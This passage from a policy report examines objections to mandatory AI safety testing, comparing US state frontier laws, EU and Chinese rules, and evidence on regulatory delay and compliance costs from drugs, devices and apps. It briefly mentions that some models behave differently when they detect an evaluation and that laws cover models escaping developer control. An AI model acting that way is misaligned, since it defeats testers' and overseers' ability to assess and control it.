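# Objections to mandatory AI safety testing: innovation, effectiveness and censorship

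## What mandatory testing and content rules require, and who objects to them

Mandatory AI safety testing means that the law requires developers to check their AI models for dangerous abilities or behaviour, usually before release. Most laws and bills of this kind apply to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, which lawmakers tend to define by the computing power used to train them. Content rules are separate laws that govern what an AI system may, must or must not generate. Critics say that such rules delay useful products, entrench large companies, require certifications that nobody can give, help foreign rivals, breach free speech law and give officials power over what models generate.

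Positions on testing have changed quickly. In 2023 OpenAI advocated licences for powerful models, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). By December 2026 no American statute made a safety review a condition of release, although three states had passed laws on frontier models and some members of Congress wanted to go much further.

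### From training to release

A developer first trains a model on a large amount of text and other data, then refines it with further training, including reinforcement learning, in which the model improves by trial and feedback. Around this time, employees often start using the model inside the company, for instance to write code or run experiments. The developer may also give outside specialists early access to look for dangerous abilities. Checks at this stage, whether by staff or outsiders, are called pre-deployment testing. When they release a model, some companies keep it on their own servers and sell access, while others publish an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

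A legislature can require a test at any of these points. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) requires a large developer to explain how it reviews its risk assessments as part of any decision to deploy a model or use it extensively in-house. The statute defines deployment as making a model available to third parties for use, modification or copying. The definition excludes access that a developer grants mainly for evaluation, so outside testers can work on a model before the developer has to publish a report. A substantially modified version of an existing model needs a new report.

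Some newer proposals would require the check earlier, before a company uses a model to help build the next one. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, finds this practical in principle but asks who would set the criteria and who would decide whether a model is safe enough. Lorica is less convinced that a model should have to undergo three to nine months of public use before a laboratory may use it in its own research. Public use may reveal little about the risk of giving a model access to a company's research tools and training systems.

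### Four levels of obligation

Voluntary testing, which companies can legally decline, is the lightest arrangement. In the United States it runs mainly through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body that tests frontier models by agreement with developers. CSIS lists agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. An executive order of June 2026 added a voluntary framework for government access to models before release.

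A disclosure duty obliges the developer to publish or report safety plans, test results or incidents, but gives officials no power to block release. Under California's SB 53, for example, large developers must publish a "frontier AI framework" explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, and must summarise their assessments of each new model in a report published no later than the model's release. Gluck, in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, points out that neither law explicitly mandates specific tests. Under SB 53, however, a developer must also comply with its own framework, and the state attorney general can seek penalties if it does not. A company that has promised in its framework to run certain tests therefore has a legal reason to run them, even though it chose the tests itself. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi et al., 2026),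 uses its title to describe this arrangement, in which companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, and government bodies check the claims.

Under required testing without a veto, the law obliges the developer to evaluate the model, but no official has to approve its release. The European Union does this for its most powerful category of models. The provider may carry out the evaluation itself. A voluntary Code of Practice, which explains how to meet the duty, calls for outside evaluators, but lets a provider go without them if the model is similar to one that already counts as safe or if the provider cannot find qualified experts.

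An approval regime, also called licensing or pre-approval, is the strictest of the four. It bars a developer from releasing a model until a public authority permits it.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a yearly outside audit, which goes beyond the California and New York laws, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the statute and examines its internal controls, but need not test the model. The act therefore remains a disclosure duty with an outside check on it. The auditor and the company may not hold a financial interest in each other, and the audit fee may not depend on the result.

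The other is registration. Both Illinois and New York forbid a large developer to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement covers the company's identity, addresses, owners and contact persons. Under the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the text of that state's amended law, it requires no judgement about safety, although the need to have it on file makes it resemble a licence. The New York office prescribes the form and can ask for further information, so critics who fear that the filing could expand have at least some basis in the text.

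### Why content rules are a different matter

All three state laws address catastrophic risk, which they define narrowly as the risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes information that is already publicly accessible in substantially similar form. The laws therefore do not cover a model's opinions, political slant or rudeness.

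Elsewhere, the line between safety testing and content rules is less clear. CSIS notes that the European code also covers societal risks, including large-scale manipulation and harm to fundamental rights. A developer can hardly assess manipulation without examining a model's output. China puts both kinds of rule in one framework. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law?* lists algorithm registration, content moderation mandates and security assessments among its parts.

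These distinctions decide which objections apply. The complaint that products will be delayed until an official approves them applies to an approval regime, and has little force against SB 53, which lets the developer publish its report on release day. The legal charge of prior restraint, meaning a government act that stops speech before publication, also applies to approval regimes, while the charge of compelled speech, meaning speech the government forces on a person or company, applies to disclosure rules. Critics do not always distinguish between these kinds of rules. R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, put New York's frontier law on a list of the ten worst state AI policies, together with Nevada's ban on AI mental healthcare and a California law on labelling the origin of content. Its general warning about paperwork and unclear reporting requirements fits the New York law well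 enough, but applies much less to a ban on a type of service.

### The rules in December 2026

Of the three state laws, only California's is in force. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). New York's amended Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the firm's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), and the Illinois act begins to apply the same day.

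| Rule | Who must comply | What they must test or publish | Can officials block release? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; most duties fall on those with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Safety framework; report at or before release; incident reports within 15 days | No | California Legislature |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Same thresholds, for models developed, deployed or operating in the state | Much the same, with incident reports within 72 hours | Not on safety grounds; large developers need a disclosure statement on file | New York State Senate |
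| Illinois, Safety Measures Act (from January 2027) | Same thresholds | Much the same, with incident reports within 72 hours; framework and yearly compliance audit from January 2028 | Not on safety grounds; large developers need a disclosure statement on file | Illinois General Assembly |
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | Providers of models at or above 10²⁵ operations, or of smaller models that the EU's AI Office designates | Model evaluation, risk assessment and mitigation, incident reports, cybersecurity | No approval before release; under Article 93 the European Commission can later demand restriction, withdrawal or recall | CSIS |
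| China, registration system | Providers of public services able to sway or mobilise public opinion | Security assessment and algorithm registration | In practice yes, since a public service needs to complete registration before launch | Brookings |
| US voluntary framework | Companies that choose to take part | Access for government testers before release | No | CSIS |

The European threshold is a tenth of the American one, so it covers many more models. CSIS cites the research group Epoch AI, which in May 2026 tracked three models above 10²⁶ operations and around fifteen between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. These counts are estimates, because developers seldom publish their training figures. Brookings estimates that five to eight companies fall under the California law. Computing power used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning also counts toward a model's total, so a model can cross the threshold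 after its original training run.

Penalties are modest for companies of this size. California can seek up to $1 million per violation. New York and Illinois can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

Three proposals in Congress, FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI, would go well beyond the state laws. *The strongest AI bills yet*, published by Transformer in December 2026, reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and that the MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. The SAFE AI draft would also place government evaluators inside companies and permit limits on how fast capabilities grow.

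The Great American AI Act, a milder bipartisan draft, would have the federal government license auditors, called "independent verification organizations", and require large developers to hire one (DLA Piper, 2026).

### Who objects, and to what

The free-market institutes in Washington mostly oppose detailed or overlapping rules, but several would accept some federal law. At the Cato Institute, Londono (2026) allows in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* that a federal framework could help consumers and industry if it overrides state laws, because a patchwork of state rules is costly and confusing. After the November elections, Londono (2026) urged light-touch legislation in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*.

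*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), compares the three state laws. AEI contributor Howell (2026) argues in *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?* that managing risk in the industries that use AI matters as much as managing the risk of frontier models. In an earlier piece, *Should Governments Regulate an AI Model Development Slowdown?*, Howell (2026) advised AI leaders to look for solutions among themselves before turning to politicians. Koonin (2026) similarly argues in *Regulating AI Development*, a Hoover Institution paper, that governments can feasibly regulate domestic uses of AI but have far less control over development at a global frontier. But a Carnegie Endowment analysis (2025) holds that rules on uses can be just as onerous as rules on models.

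A narrower complaint is about how the law defines frontier AI. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) warns that too broad a definition would burden relatively benign models.

Investors and start-ups worry about costs that reach them indirectly. Brookings reports that some venture capital investors feared SB 53 would raise costs for the companies in their portfolios, though others now regard good governance as a sign of maturity. Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) argues that rules for the largest models also affect the small firms that build on them. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 and OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill, even though others oppose such rules on large developers' behalf. Some critics are suspicious of that support. Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) reports that David Sacks, an investor and adviser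 to President Trump, dismissed a plan for federal rules from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that companies shape to their own advantage. Levi and colleagues note that the Trump administration strongly opposes state laws that regulate AI developers.

Free-speech groups base their objections on the First Amendment, which restricts government control of expression. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE) and TechFreedom, a technology policy group, are the best known in this debate. They object mainly to content rules and to disclosure requirements that compel companies to speak, so their objections apply only partly to testing.

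Developers of open-weight models object that they cannot recall a model once others have copied it, whereas a company can switch off a model on its own servers. California's earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut models down. According to CSIS, it also expected them to control derivatives, meaning copies and modified versions. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024, and none of the three state laws contains a shutdown requirement. The objection still applies to any future rule that assumes developers can control a model after release.

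Some researchers doubt that the tests are reliable. A test can show that a model has a dangerous ability, but if testers do not find one, they may not have looked hard enough, and some models behave differently when they detect an evaluation. These researchers do not necessarily oppose regulation, and some want stricter testing by outsiders.

Many objectors accept voluntary testing. An opinion article in the Washington Examiner opposes a licensing system but recommends CAISI's agreements with developers as an early warning for the government and the public. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, would add an incentive. Private bodies under government oversight would certify developers who opt in, and certification would protect them from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. Lorica, who by default would apply existing law sector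 by sector, goes further and supports independent evaluators with real access to internal models, as well as short delays to finish safety tests. Lorica worries about who pays the testers. Before the financial crisis, banks paid the agencies that rated their securities, and many risky securities received top grades.

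## How waiting for a safety review could slow innovation

An approval regime makes the public wait to use a model after the developer has finished it. Critics argue that, besides losing time, the developer earns less money and gets less feedback for the next model. Mandatory tests can cause delay even if the regulator cannot block a release, provided they take time that the developer would not otherwise have spent.

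### From a review to less investment

In May 2026 the White House was considering whether to require developers to prove that advanced AI systems were safe before releasing them. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, compared the idea to the Food and Drug Administration's review of medicines. Castro, in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, replied that developers often work in cycles of months, while federal reviews are slower and less flexible. For example, the Federal Aviation Administration takes five to nine years to review the safety of a new aircraft. Castro expects that a similar requirement for AI would cause delay, uncertainty and compliance costs, which would lead companies to experiment less.

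A 60-day review delays a model's release by 60 days unless the developer has other work to finish first. During the delay, users go without the new model's improvements, and the developer goes without their payments, bug reports and examples of use. If a rival releases a better model on schedule six months after the developer's original release date, the delayed model has four months instead of six to earn back its training cost. Investors who expect this at every release may put less money into the next model. The loss is smaller if a review delays the rival's model by the same 60 days, because the developer's model then still has six months on the market and its income arrives later.

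The aircraft figure shows that a federal review can take years, but it is weak evidence of how long a review of an AI model would take. A long delay would also do more damage to an AI developer. An aircraft manufacturer can recover from the wait because it can sell a design for decades, whereas an AI model would be obsolete after waiting five years.

Critics also doubt that officials would keep reviews short. Ross Marchand of the Taxpayers Protection Alliance, writing in the Washington Examiner, cites two Hoover Institution scholars who argued in 2007 that regulators unfamiliar with a technology demand unnecessary tests to protect themselves. The incentive is plausible, since the public sees the harm from products that officials approve but seldom the benefits of those they hold back. Marchand also points out that the FDA approved 46 new drugs in 2025, about as many as ten years earlier,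 while the number in testing rose from around 11,000 before the pandemic to more than 14,000 from 2022 onward. These figures are less convincing, because drugs spend years in trials and many fail, so approvals would not yet reflect that increase even if the FDA worked quickly. Castro rejects the comparison with medicines and regards models as closer to software or publishing.

Frazier (2025) argues in *A Framework to Govern AI Innovation* that innovation is cumulative, so slower progress now means slower progress later. How much the delays from safety reviews add up depends on whether work on each model has to wait for the previous one's release. If a developer keeps working on the next model during a 30-day review, users get each model 30 days late. If work on the next model can start only after the previous one is released, the delay grows by 30 days each time and reaches 300 days after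 ten models. A review that applies only to public release is closer to the first case, because staff can still use the model for research, although they lose what they would have learned from customers. Rules that also restrict a company's internal use of a new model would cause more of the delay to accumulate.

### When a review is worth the delay

A review is worthwhile if the harm it prevents is greater than what people lose by waiting, plus the cost of the tests:

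Net benefit = (p × s × H) − (d × v) − c

Here p is the chance that the model has a serious hazard, s is the share of that hazard that the review removes and the developer would not have removed anyway, and H is the size of the harm in dollars. The delay in days is d, the value lost per day is v, and the cost of testing is c. The daily value covers only what the new model adds to those already available, so it is much smaller than the value of AI as a whole. Setting the net benefit to zero gives the break-even chance of a hazard:

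p = (d × v + c) ÷ (s × H)

The numbers below are illustrative and do not describe any real model. They are based on three assumptions: a 2% chance of a hazard that would cause $100 billion in harm, a loss of $10 million for each day of delay, and $20 million in testing costs.

| Illustrative review | Expected harm prevented | Cost of delay and testing | Net benefit | Break-even chance of a hazard |
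|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days, removes 25% of the hazard | $500 million | $320 million | $180 million | 1.28% |
| 90 days, removes 25% of the hazard | $500 million | $920 million | −$420 million | 3.68% |
| 90 days, removes 50% of the hazard | $1,000 million | $920 million | $80 million | 1.84% |

The 30-day review is worth its delay here, but a 90-day review that finds nothing more is not. A 90-day review that removes half of the hazard is better than no review but worse than the 30-day one, because the extra 60 days cost $600 million and prevent only another $500 million in expected harm. To justify the extra time, the longer review would have to remove at least 55% of the hazard.

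The result also depends heavily on the size of the harm. Under the state laws, property damage above $1 billion in a single incident counts as catastrophic. If the harm were only $1 billion, the 30-day review would cost $320 million and could prevent at most $250 million of harm, so it would not pay for itself even if the hazard were certain. People who worry about much larger disasters can therefore favour a review that looks wasteful to someone thinking of a $1 billion accident. The formula also counts a small chance of an enormous loss as no worse than a certain loss of the same average size. Anyone who wants extra insurance against disaster would accept a longer wait than the formula implies.

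Developers can use their sales to estimate the cost of a day's delay, but nobody has reliable figures for the hazard or for how much of it a review would remove. Economists have studied both the losses from delay and the safety benefits of review in older industries, mainly medicine.

### How many products stricter review has held back

Until 1962 the FDA had at most 180 days to block a new drug whose manufacturer had not shown it to be safe. Amendments passed that year also required proof that a new drug worked, removed the time limit and gave the agency control over clinical tests. Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, found that the number of drugs with a new chemical formula fell from an average of 41.5 a year in 1951–62 to 16.1 in 1963–70.

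To estimate how much of this decline the law had caused, Peltzman fitted a statistical model to the years 1948–62 that predicted the number of new drugs from the size of the drug market, spending on doctors and the stock of drugs already developed. The model predicted about 41 new drugs a year after 1962, so Peltzman attributed the whole decline to the amendments. American companies introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as British ones in 1960–61 but only about half as many in 1966–71, which also supports a large effect. After subtracting the money patients no longer wasted on ineffective drugs, Peltzman estimated that their net loss was equivalent to a 5–10% tax on drug purchases.

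The statistical model uses only 15 yearly observations, however, and the number of new drugs had already dropped from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the amendments passed. The model accounts for that earlier drop, but a forecast based on so few years could easily miss another cause of the later drop.

Medical devices offer better evidence, because the FDA has moved some types to lighter review and left similar ones where they were. High-risk (Class III) devices generally need clinical evidence and approval before sale. Moderate-risk (Class II) devices usually need only be shown to be substantially equivalent to one already on the market. *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) used four decades of records to compare reclassified types with similar unaffected ones before and after the change. After a move from Class III to Class II, patent filings and submissions to the FDA rose by 140–315%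 relative to the comparison groups. The number of companies entering the market for the first time rose by 600%.

Those percentages start from small numbers, but the effect is still large. *Comments on “Regulating the Innovators”*, Fiedler's discussion of an earlier version of the study, lists increases of 15 patents a year from a base of 8 and 2.3 new devices a year from a base of 0.5. Moving devices from Class II to Class I lowered the price of outpatient procedures that used them by 32%, but increased patents only modestly. Most of the gain in innovation therefore came from easing the strictest kind of review, which most resembles an approval regime for AI.

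But all of these devices were established types, and the FDA had years of experience with them before it relaxed the rules. Rogers finds premarket review compelling for high-risk, groundbreaking products, and most people who want frontier models tested would say the models fit that description.

### What the extra testing bought

A fall in new products is not a loss if the missing ones were useless or dangerous. Peltzman looked for evidence that the 1962 amendments had kept out mainly ineffective drugs and found little. The best evidence for the law came from the American Medical Association's drug evaluations. Using these, Peltzman classed 16 of 80 drugs introduced in 1960–62 as ineffective, or as no better than a cheaper alternative, against 9 of 94 introduced in 1964–70. The difference was slightly too small to be statistically significant by the usual standard, and Peltzman did not accept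 it as proof.

Congress passed the amendments after thalidomide had caused deformities in babies in Europe, but the FDA had already kept the drug off the American market under the older law. Peltzman's figures therefore describe the cost of adding proof of effectiveness and an unlimited review period to an existing safety check, not the cost of the safety check itself. The 1973 article leaves the effects on safety to a longer study, which, as Reason magazine summarised it, weighed two extra years of testing against the benefit of preventing a disaster like thalidomide. According to Peltzman, the law's estimated cost was even higher when unusually harmful and unusually beneficial drugs were included.

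A later study, *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality* (Grennan and Town, 2020), was much more favourable to testing. It examined coronary stents, the small tubes that hold open narrowed heart arteries, from 2004 to 2013. European rules required manufacturers to show that a stent was safe. American rules also required proof that it was effective, which often meant a large clinical trial. European doctors could choose from 39 stents on average and American doctors from 11, and stents that reached both markets arrived in Europe ten months earlier. But researchers had published a clinical trial for 20% of the stents sold only in Europe, compared with 85% of FDA-approved stents. The trials of FDA-approved stents were also larger, averaging 1,313 patients against 280.

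Grennan and Town then looked at how European hospitals used stents while the American trials were running. Hospitals' use of the stents being tested grew and became steadier over time, which suggests that doctors valued the results. Use of other stents did not follow this pattern. From prices, sales and trial results, Grennan and Town estimated that the total benefit to patients and manufacturers would be greatest with at least 16–17 months more testing than Europe required. That level of testing was statistically indistinguishable from American policy. More testing would have raised the total benefit in Europe by 3–7%.

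This is the strongest evidence in these studies that a long wait can be worthwhile, but it comes from one product, and both regions already required proof of safety. It shows the value of knowing how well a stent works, but not how much safety testing is best. Grennan and Town also found that the best length of a trial rises with the quality of existing products and falls with the cost of testing. By the same logic, users lose less while waiting for a new AI model when good ones are already available.

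Rogers found no clear evidence that lighter review made established devices less safe. After devices moved from Class III to Class II, serious adverse events rose, but the increase was not statistically significant. ProMarket's *For the FDA, Fewer Regulations Can Create Safer Products* (2023), an earlier account of this research, reports that hospitalisations related to the devices increased while deaths and life-threatening events did not change. In a summary, Fiedler calls the signs mixed and the data somewhat noisy, so the studies do not rule out some harm.

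Serious adverse events fell after device types moved from Class II to Class I. Rogers attributes this partly to lawsuits. A manufacturer whose device no longer needed FDA clearance could not use that clearance as a defence in court, and so had more reason to prevent injuries. The improvement was concentrated among larger companies, which cannot easily escape damages through bankruptcy. A later round of deregulation, after manufacturers had already lost that defence, had no detectable effect on safety. For AI, this suggests that lighter review is safer where courts can hold developers responsible. The finding is less reassuring about a disaster so large that no developer could pay for it. Rogers also warns that easing review early, while people are still discovering how a type of device can fail, can increase risk as well as innovation.

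### Unpredictable waits

Companies can plan for a delay of known length more easily than for one that might end at any time. *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (Stern, 2017) found that, in American approvals from 1977 to 2007, the first company to bring out a new type of high-risk medical device spent 7.2 months (34%) longer in the approval process than the next one. Stern estimated that this extra wait cost at least 7% of the total expense of bringing such a device to market. The longer wait gives companies a reason to let somebody else go first, and it is a heavier burden for small firms with little money.

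Stern found that approval times had little to do with how novel the technology was, but fell meaningfully once the FDA had published objective guidelines for a type of device. Part of the wait apparently came from uncertainty about what the regulator required. The first developer to go through an AI approval regime could face the same uncertainty, unless officials published their tests and pass marks beforehand.

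Research on genetically modified crops also suggests that the length and predictability of a review matter more than whether one is required. *Risk-appropriate regulations for gene-editing technologies* cites a finding by Smyth, McDonald and Falck-Zepeda that businesses suspended further investment when decisions took longer than six years, whereas consistent and timely regulation did not create undue uncertainty. It also cites work on new food products, which typically take 12–18 months to authorise. With that delay, companies could still expect an average return of 21.3%, within their usual target of 15–25%. No AI company could tolerate 18 months as easily, but investment in AI may well also fall once a delay crosses some threshold.

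People who cite evidence that delay slows innovation can be more confident than the evidence justifies. *The European Medical Device Ecosystem*, a 2026 review, reports that until recently the claim that slow EU device rules reduce innovation rested largely on companies' own accounts. Newer work models the mechanism. Because patents run from the date of filing, a longer assessment leaves less time to sell the device under patent. In that model, three extra years of protection for Class III devices would raise development effort aimed at the EU by about 13%. The estimate depends on the model's assumptions, and AI developers rely less on long patents than on being early to market.

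### Apps after the EU's data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, does not make companies wait for approval before they release an app, so studies of it show how the cost of compliance can reduce innovation even without a wait. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About a third disappeared when the law took effect, and the rate at which new apps appeared fell by 47.2%. The number of new apps that went on to reach 10,000 or 100,000 installations fell almost as much, so the missing apps included ones that many people would have used. The study estimates a long-run loss of 32% in consumer surplus, the value that users get from apps beyond what they pay.

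A University of Oxford (2022) response argues that Google caused much of the decline. In late 2017 the company announced that it would remove outdated apps, and it was also improving its detection of copies and other low-quality apps. The Play Store lost 116,654 apps in one day more than a month before the GDPR took effect. Apple's store, also covered by the GDPR, had no comparable drop. Janßen and colleagues considered changes in Google's policies but thought these changes came too early or too late to explain the fall. They also acknowledge that apps unaffected by the GDPR are hard to find, because the law applies to any company that handles the personal data of people in the EU.

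The Oxford criticism makes the headline figure of a third unreliable, but other evidence remains. Janßen and colleagues also surveyed 650 German app developers in 2019. One in seven reported removing an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app that was already developed. These figures rely on developers' own accounts, but they don't depend on Google's changes to its store. For AI, they support a modest version of the objection, that compliance costs lead some companies to withdraw or abandon products. They don't show how much a 30- or 90-day safety review would cost.

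### Which laws have kept AI from European users

On 1 April 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns. It lifted the ban late that month after OpenAI responded. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) studied the effect of the ban by comparing the public activity of programmers in Italy, Austria and France on the code-hosting site GitHub. They reported that Italian developers' output fell by about 50% for two business days and then recovered.

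That result applied to one measure, the daily chance that a developer with an employer or other organisation listed would publish a new version of a piece of software. This chance fell by 1.2 percentage points from about 2.4%. Overall activity did not fall, and developers without a listed organisation showed no systematic effect.

The researchers have since replaced that paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), which used a larger sample of more than 36,000 people, added Spain to the comparison and looked at the first four working days after the ban. Experienced developers' overall output did not change systematically, although they did slightly less routine work such as fixing bugs. Less experienced developers became about 10% more likely to produce something on the first two working days, and the quality of their work improved.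 Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that early ChatGPT gave faulty answers to difficult programming questions and that beginners were slow to notice and correct them.

People who still cite the 50% figure are therefore relying on a result that the same researchers have since superseded. The newer finding also gives the other side little support. Italians could get around the ban with a virtual private network, and GitHub Copilot and other AI tools remained available. Today's models can often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so losing one now would probably set a programmer back more than losing ChatGPT did in 2023. The ban also removed a product people were already using, whereas a review before release withholds an improvement they have not yet had.

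More recently, Apple delayed the new version of its Siri assistant in the EU. Its June 2026 press release, *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27*, said that European iPhones and iPads would not get the assistant with that year's software update. Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law, and said that regulators had rejected all its proposals for launching Siri AI while safely supporting rival assistants. The EU blamed Apple, according to ABC News' *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout* (2026). *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe* (Stan, 2026) reported that Apple's AI features had come late to Europe once before, and that this time the company gave no release date.

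Apple still planned to offer Siri AI on its European Mac computers and Vision headsets. If AI safety or data protection law had been the obstacle, it would probably have affected those devices too. This fits Apple's explanation that competition law was the issue, but it does not settle whether Apple or the regulators were being unreasonable. A safety test did not cause the delay in either the Italian or the Apple case. Both cases are fair evidence that European regulation can keep AI products from users, but they provide little evidence about the burden of testing frontier models for dangerous abilities.

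### Shorter waits and voluntary delays

A 90-day review can delay a release by less than 90 days if developers let testers examine an early version while engineers continue to refine the model, prepare servers and write documentation. In the illustrative example, a review that starts 60 days before the planned release delays it by only 30 days. If the review removes half of the hazard, the shorter delay raises its net benefit from $80 million to $680 million. But further training can change the model after testers have seen it, and they then need to repeat some checks on the final version. An agency that insists on seeing only the finished model would lose most of the advantage of starting early.

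Regulators can also learn some of what they need to know after release. Grennan and Town estimate that the total benefit would rise by 15–18% in the extreme case where monitoring stents in ordinary use was as informative as a clinical trial and cost nothing extra, because regulators could approve products sooner without giving up information. For AI, monitoring after release would work best where the developer can still withdraw or repair the model, and would help little against a hazard that does its damage in the first week.

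Supporters of testing also argue that it can increase the use of AI by making people trust it. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, cites a global survey by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 54% of respondents were wary of AI. The survey does not show that people would use a model more if an independent body had tested it, and many people use products they distrust. The stent study is better evidence, because doctors used the devices more as trial results came in. Peltzman considered whether official evaluation of medicines might raise demand enough to encourage more new drugs, but the number of new drugs fell. Greater trust may offset some of the harm from delay, but it would be unwise to count on it to offset all of it.

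Developers also hold back models when no law requires it. Hatheway mentions Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model because of cybersecurity risks, which weakens the claim that developers would always release sooner if no law stopped them. But if a developer would have found the hazard and stopped the release anyway, a mandatory review prevents no further harm, and any extra days it takes are wasted. A review is most useful for a developer that would otherwise skip the tests or ignore the results. Hatheway objects to leaving that choice to a few executives, whose successors may decide differently. A legal requirement to run the tests and act on the results would make the precaution depend less on who is in charge, and it need not add much delay for a company that already does both.

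## How compliance costs could favour large companies

Companies must also pay for staff, lawyers, auditors and computing to comply with safety rules. Many of these costs depend little on how much a company sells. A developer needs one safety framework and one set of reports whether it has a thousand customers or a hundred million. These fixed costs take a larger share of a small company's revenue, so they can deter new companies from entering the market. Established companies may therefore welcome a rule despite the expense, because it is a heavier burden for potential rivals.

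### The same bill for two companies

Suppose a rule costs every developer $5 million a year. That is 1% of revenue for a company with $500 million in sales and 50% for a company with $10 million. If both companies' profits are normally a tenth of revenue, the larger company's profit falls from $50 million to $45 million, while the smaller company's $1 million profit becomes a $4 million loss. The larger company can recover the cost by raising prices 1%, provided it keeps its customers. The same increase would bring the smaller company only $100,000.

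The larger company still pays $5 million, so it gains only if the rule brings it more than that in extra profit. If it keeps half of each additional dollar of sales as profit, it needs more than $10 million in extra sales, and $10 million is the total sales of one small rival. If it keeps a tenth, it needs more than $50 million, the total sales of five such rivals. Supporting an expensive rule therefore makes commercial sense mainly when the rule would keep out many competitors, or one that would have grown large.

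A threshold can change the result completely:

| Who must comply | Company with $500 million in revenue | Company with $10 million in revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Every developer | $5 million (1%) | $5 million (50%) |
| Developers with more than $100 million in revenue | $5 million (1%) | Nothing |
| Developers of models above a computing threshold, if only the smaller company trains one | Nothing | $5 million (50%) |
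| Developers above a computing threshold and with more than $500 million in revenue | Nothing | Nothing |

The last row resembles the three state laws, which would exempt even the larger company from most of their duties. The leading developers are far bigger than that company. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, cites a report that Anthropic's sales had reached a pace of $65 billion a year. $5 million is less than 0.01% of that.

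A threshold based only on computing can cover a company with few sales, but comparing its compliance costs with its revenue may exaggerate the burden. If a start-up has raised enough from investors to spend $100 million on training, a compliance cost of $5 million a year would be unwelcome but probably wouldn't put it out of business. The falling price of computing is a more serious problem. If the price of a given amount halved every two years, the same training run would cost $25 million after four years, and a threshold meant for the largest companies would start to cover much smaller ones.

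David Sacks, the investor and Trump adviser, made this objection in October 2026 to a draft federal bill written by Anthropic. The draft treated models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as frontier models, and Sacks predicted that the bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). His prediction is reasonable if the threshold stays fixed and the bill has no revenue test. In the count cited by CSIS, most of the models above 10²⁵ operations were still below the states' higher threshold. Sacks also accepted that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies.

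Thresholds can discourage growth too. In the example, a company with exactly $500 million in revenue would owe $5 million a year as soon as it earned a dollar more, and at a 10% profit margin it would need another $50 million in sales to make up the loss. *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, 2023) studied this effect in France, where many labour regulations begin at 50 employees. The share of companies that innovated fell sharply just below that threshold, and companies there responded less to new demand for their products. Using a model of economic growth, the paper estimated that the regulations reduced economy-wide innovation by about 5%. The loss was in incremental innovation, not radical breakthroughs.

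A 50-employee limit affects many growing firms, while few AI developers have revenue close to $500 million. The French result is therefore better evidence against low thresholds than against those in the state laws. Lawmakers could also reduce the effect by phasing in duties as a company grows.

### What the cost estimates measure

Most published estimates of the cost of AI rules do not concern frontier testing. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025), an AEI analysis, starts with California's official estimates for new privacy rules. One set covers businesses that use automated technology for significant decisions, such as those about loans, housing or jobs. State economists assumed that programmers would need 240 to 360 hours to make the changes, at $91.14 an hour, or $21,874–$32,810 per business in the first year. They expected later years to cost 15–30% as much.

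A second analysis, *The Hidden Price Tag of California's AI Oversight Bill* (Rinehart, 2025), used four language models to estimate the cost of AB 1018, a broader California bill on automated decisions. Given the bill's text, the models estimated the hours of work and set the hourly rates. Rinehart had used the same method on New York's RAISE Act in June 2025, before the state amended it. The table shows these figures alongside one for a federal reporting rule proposed under President Biden and one for the EU.

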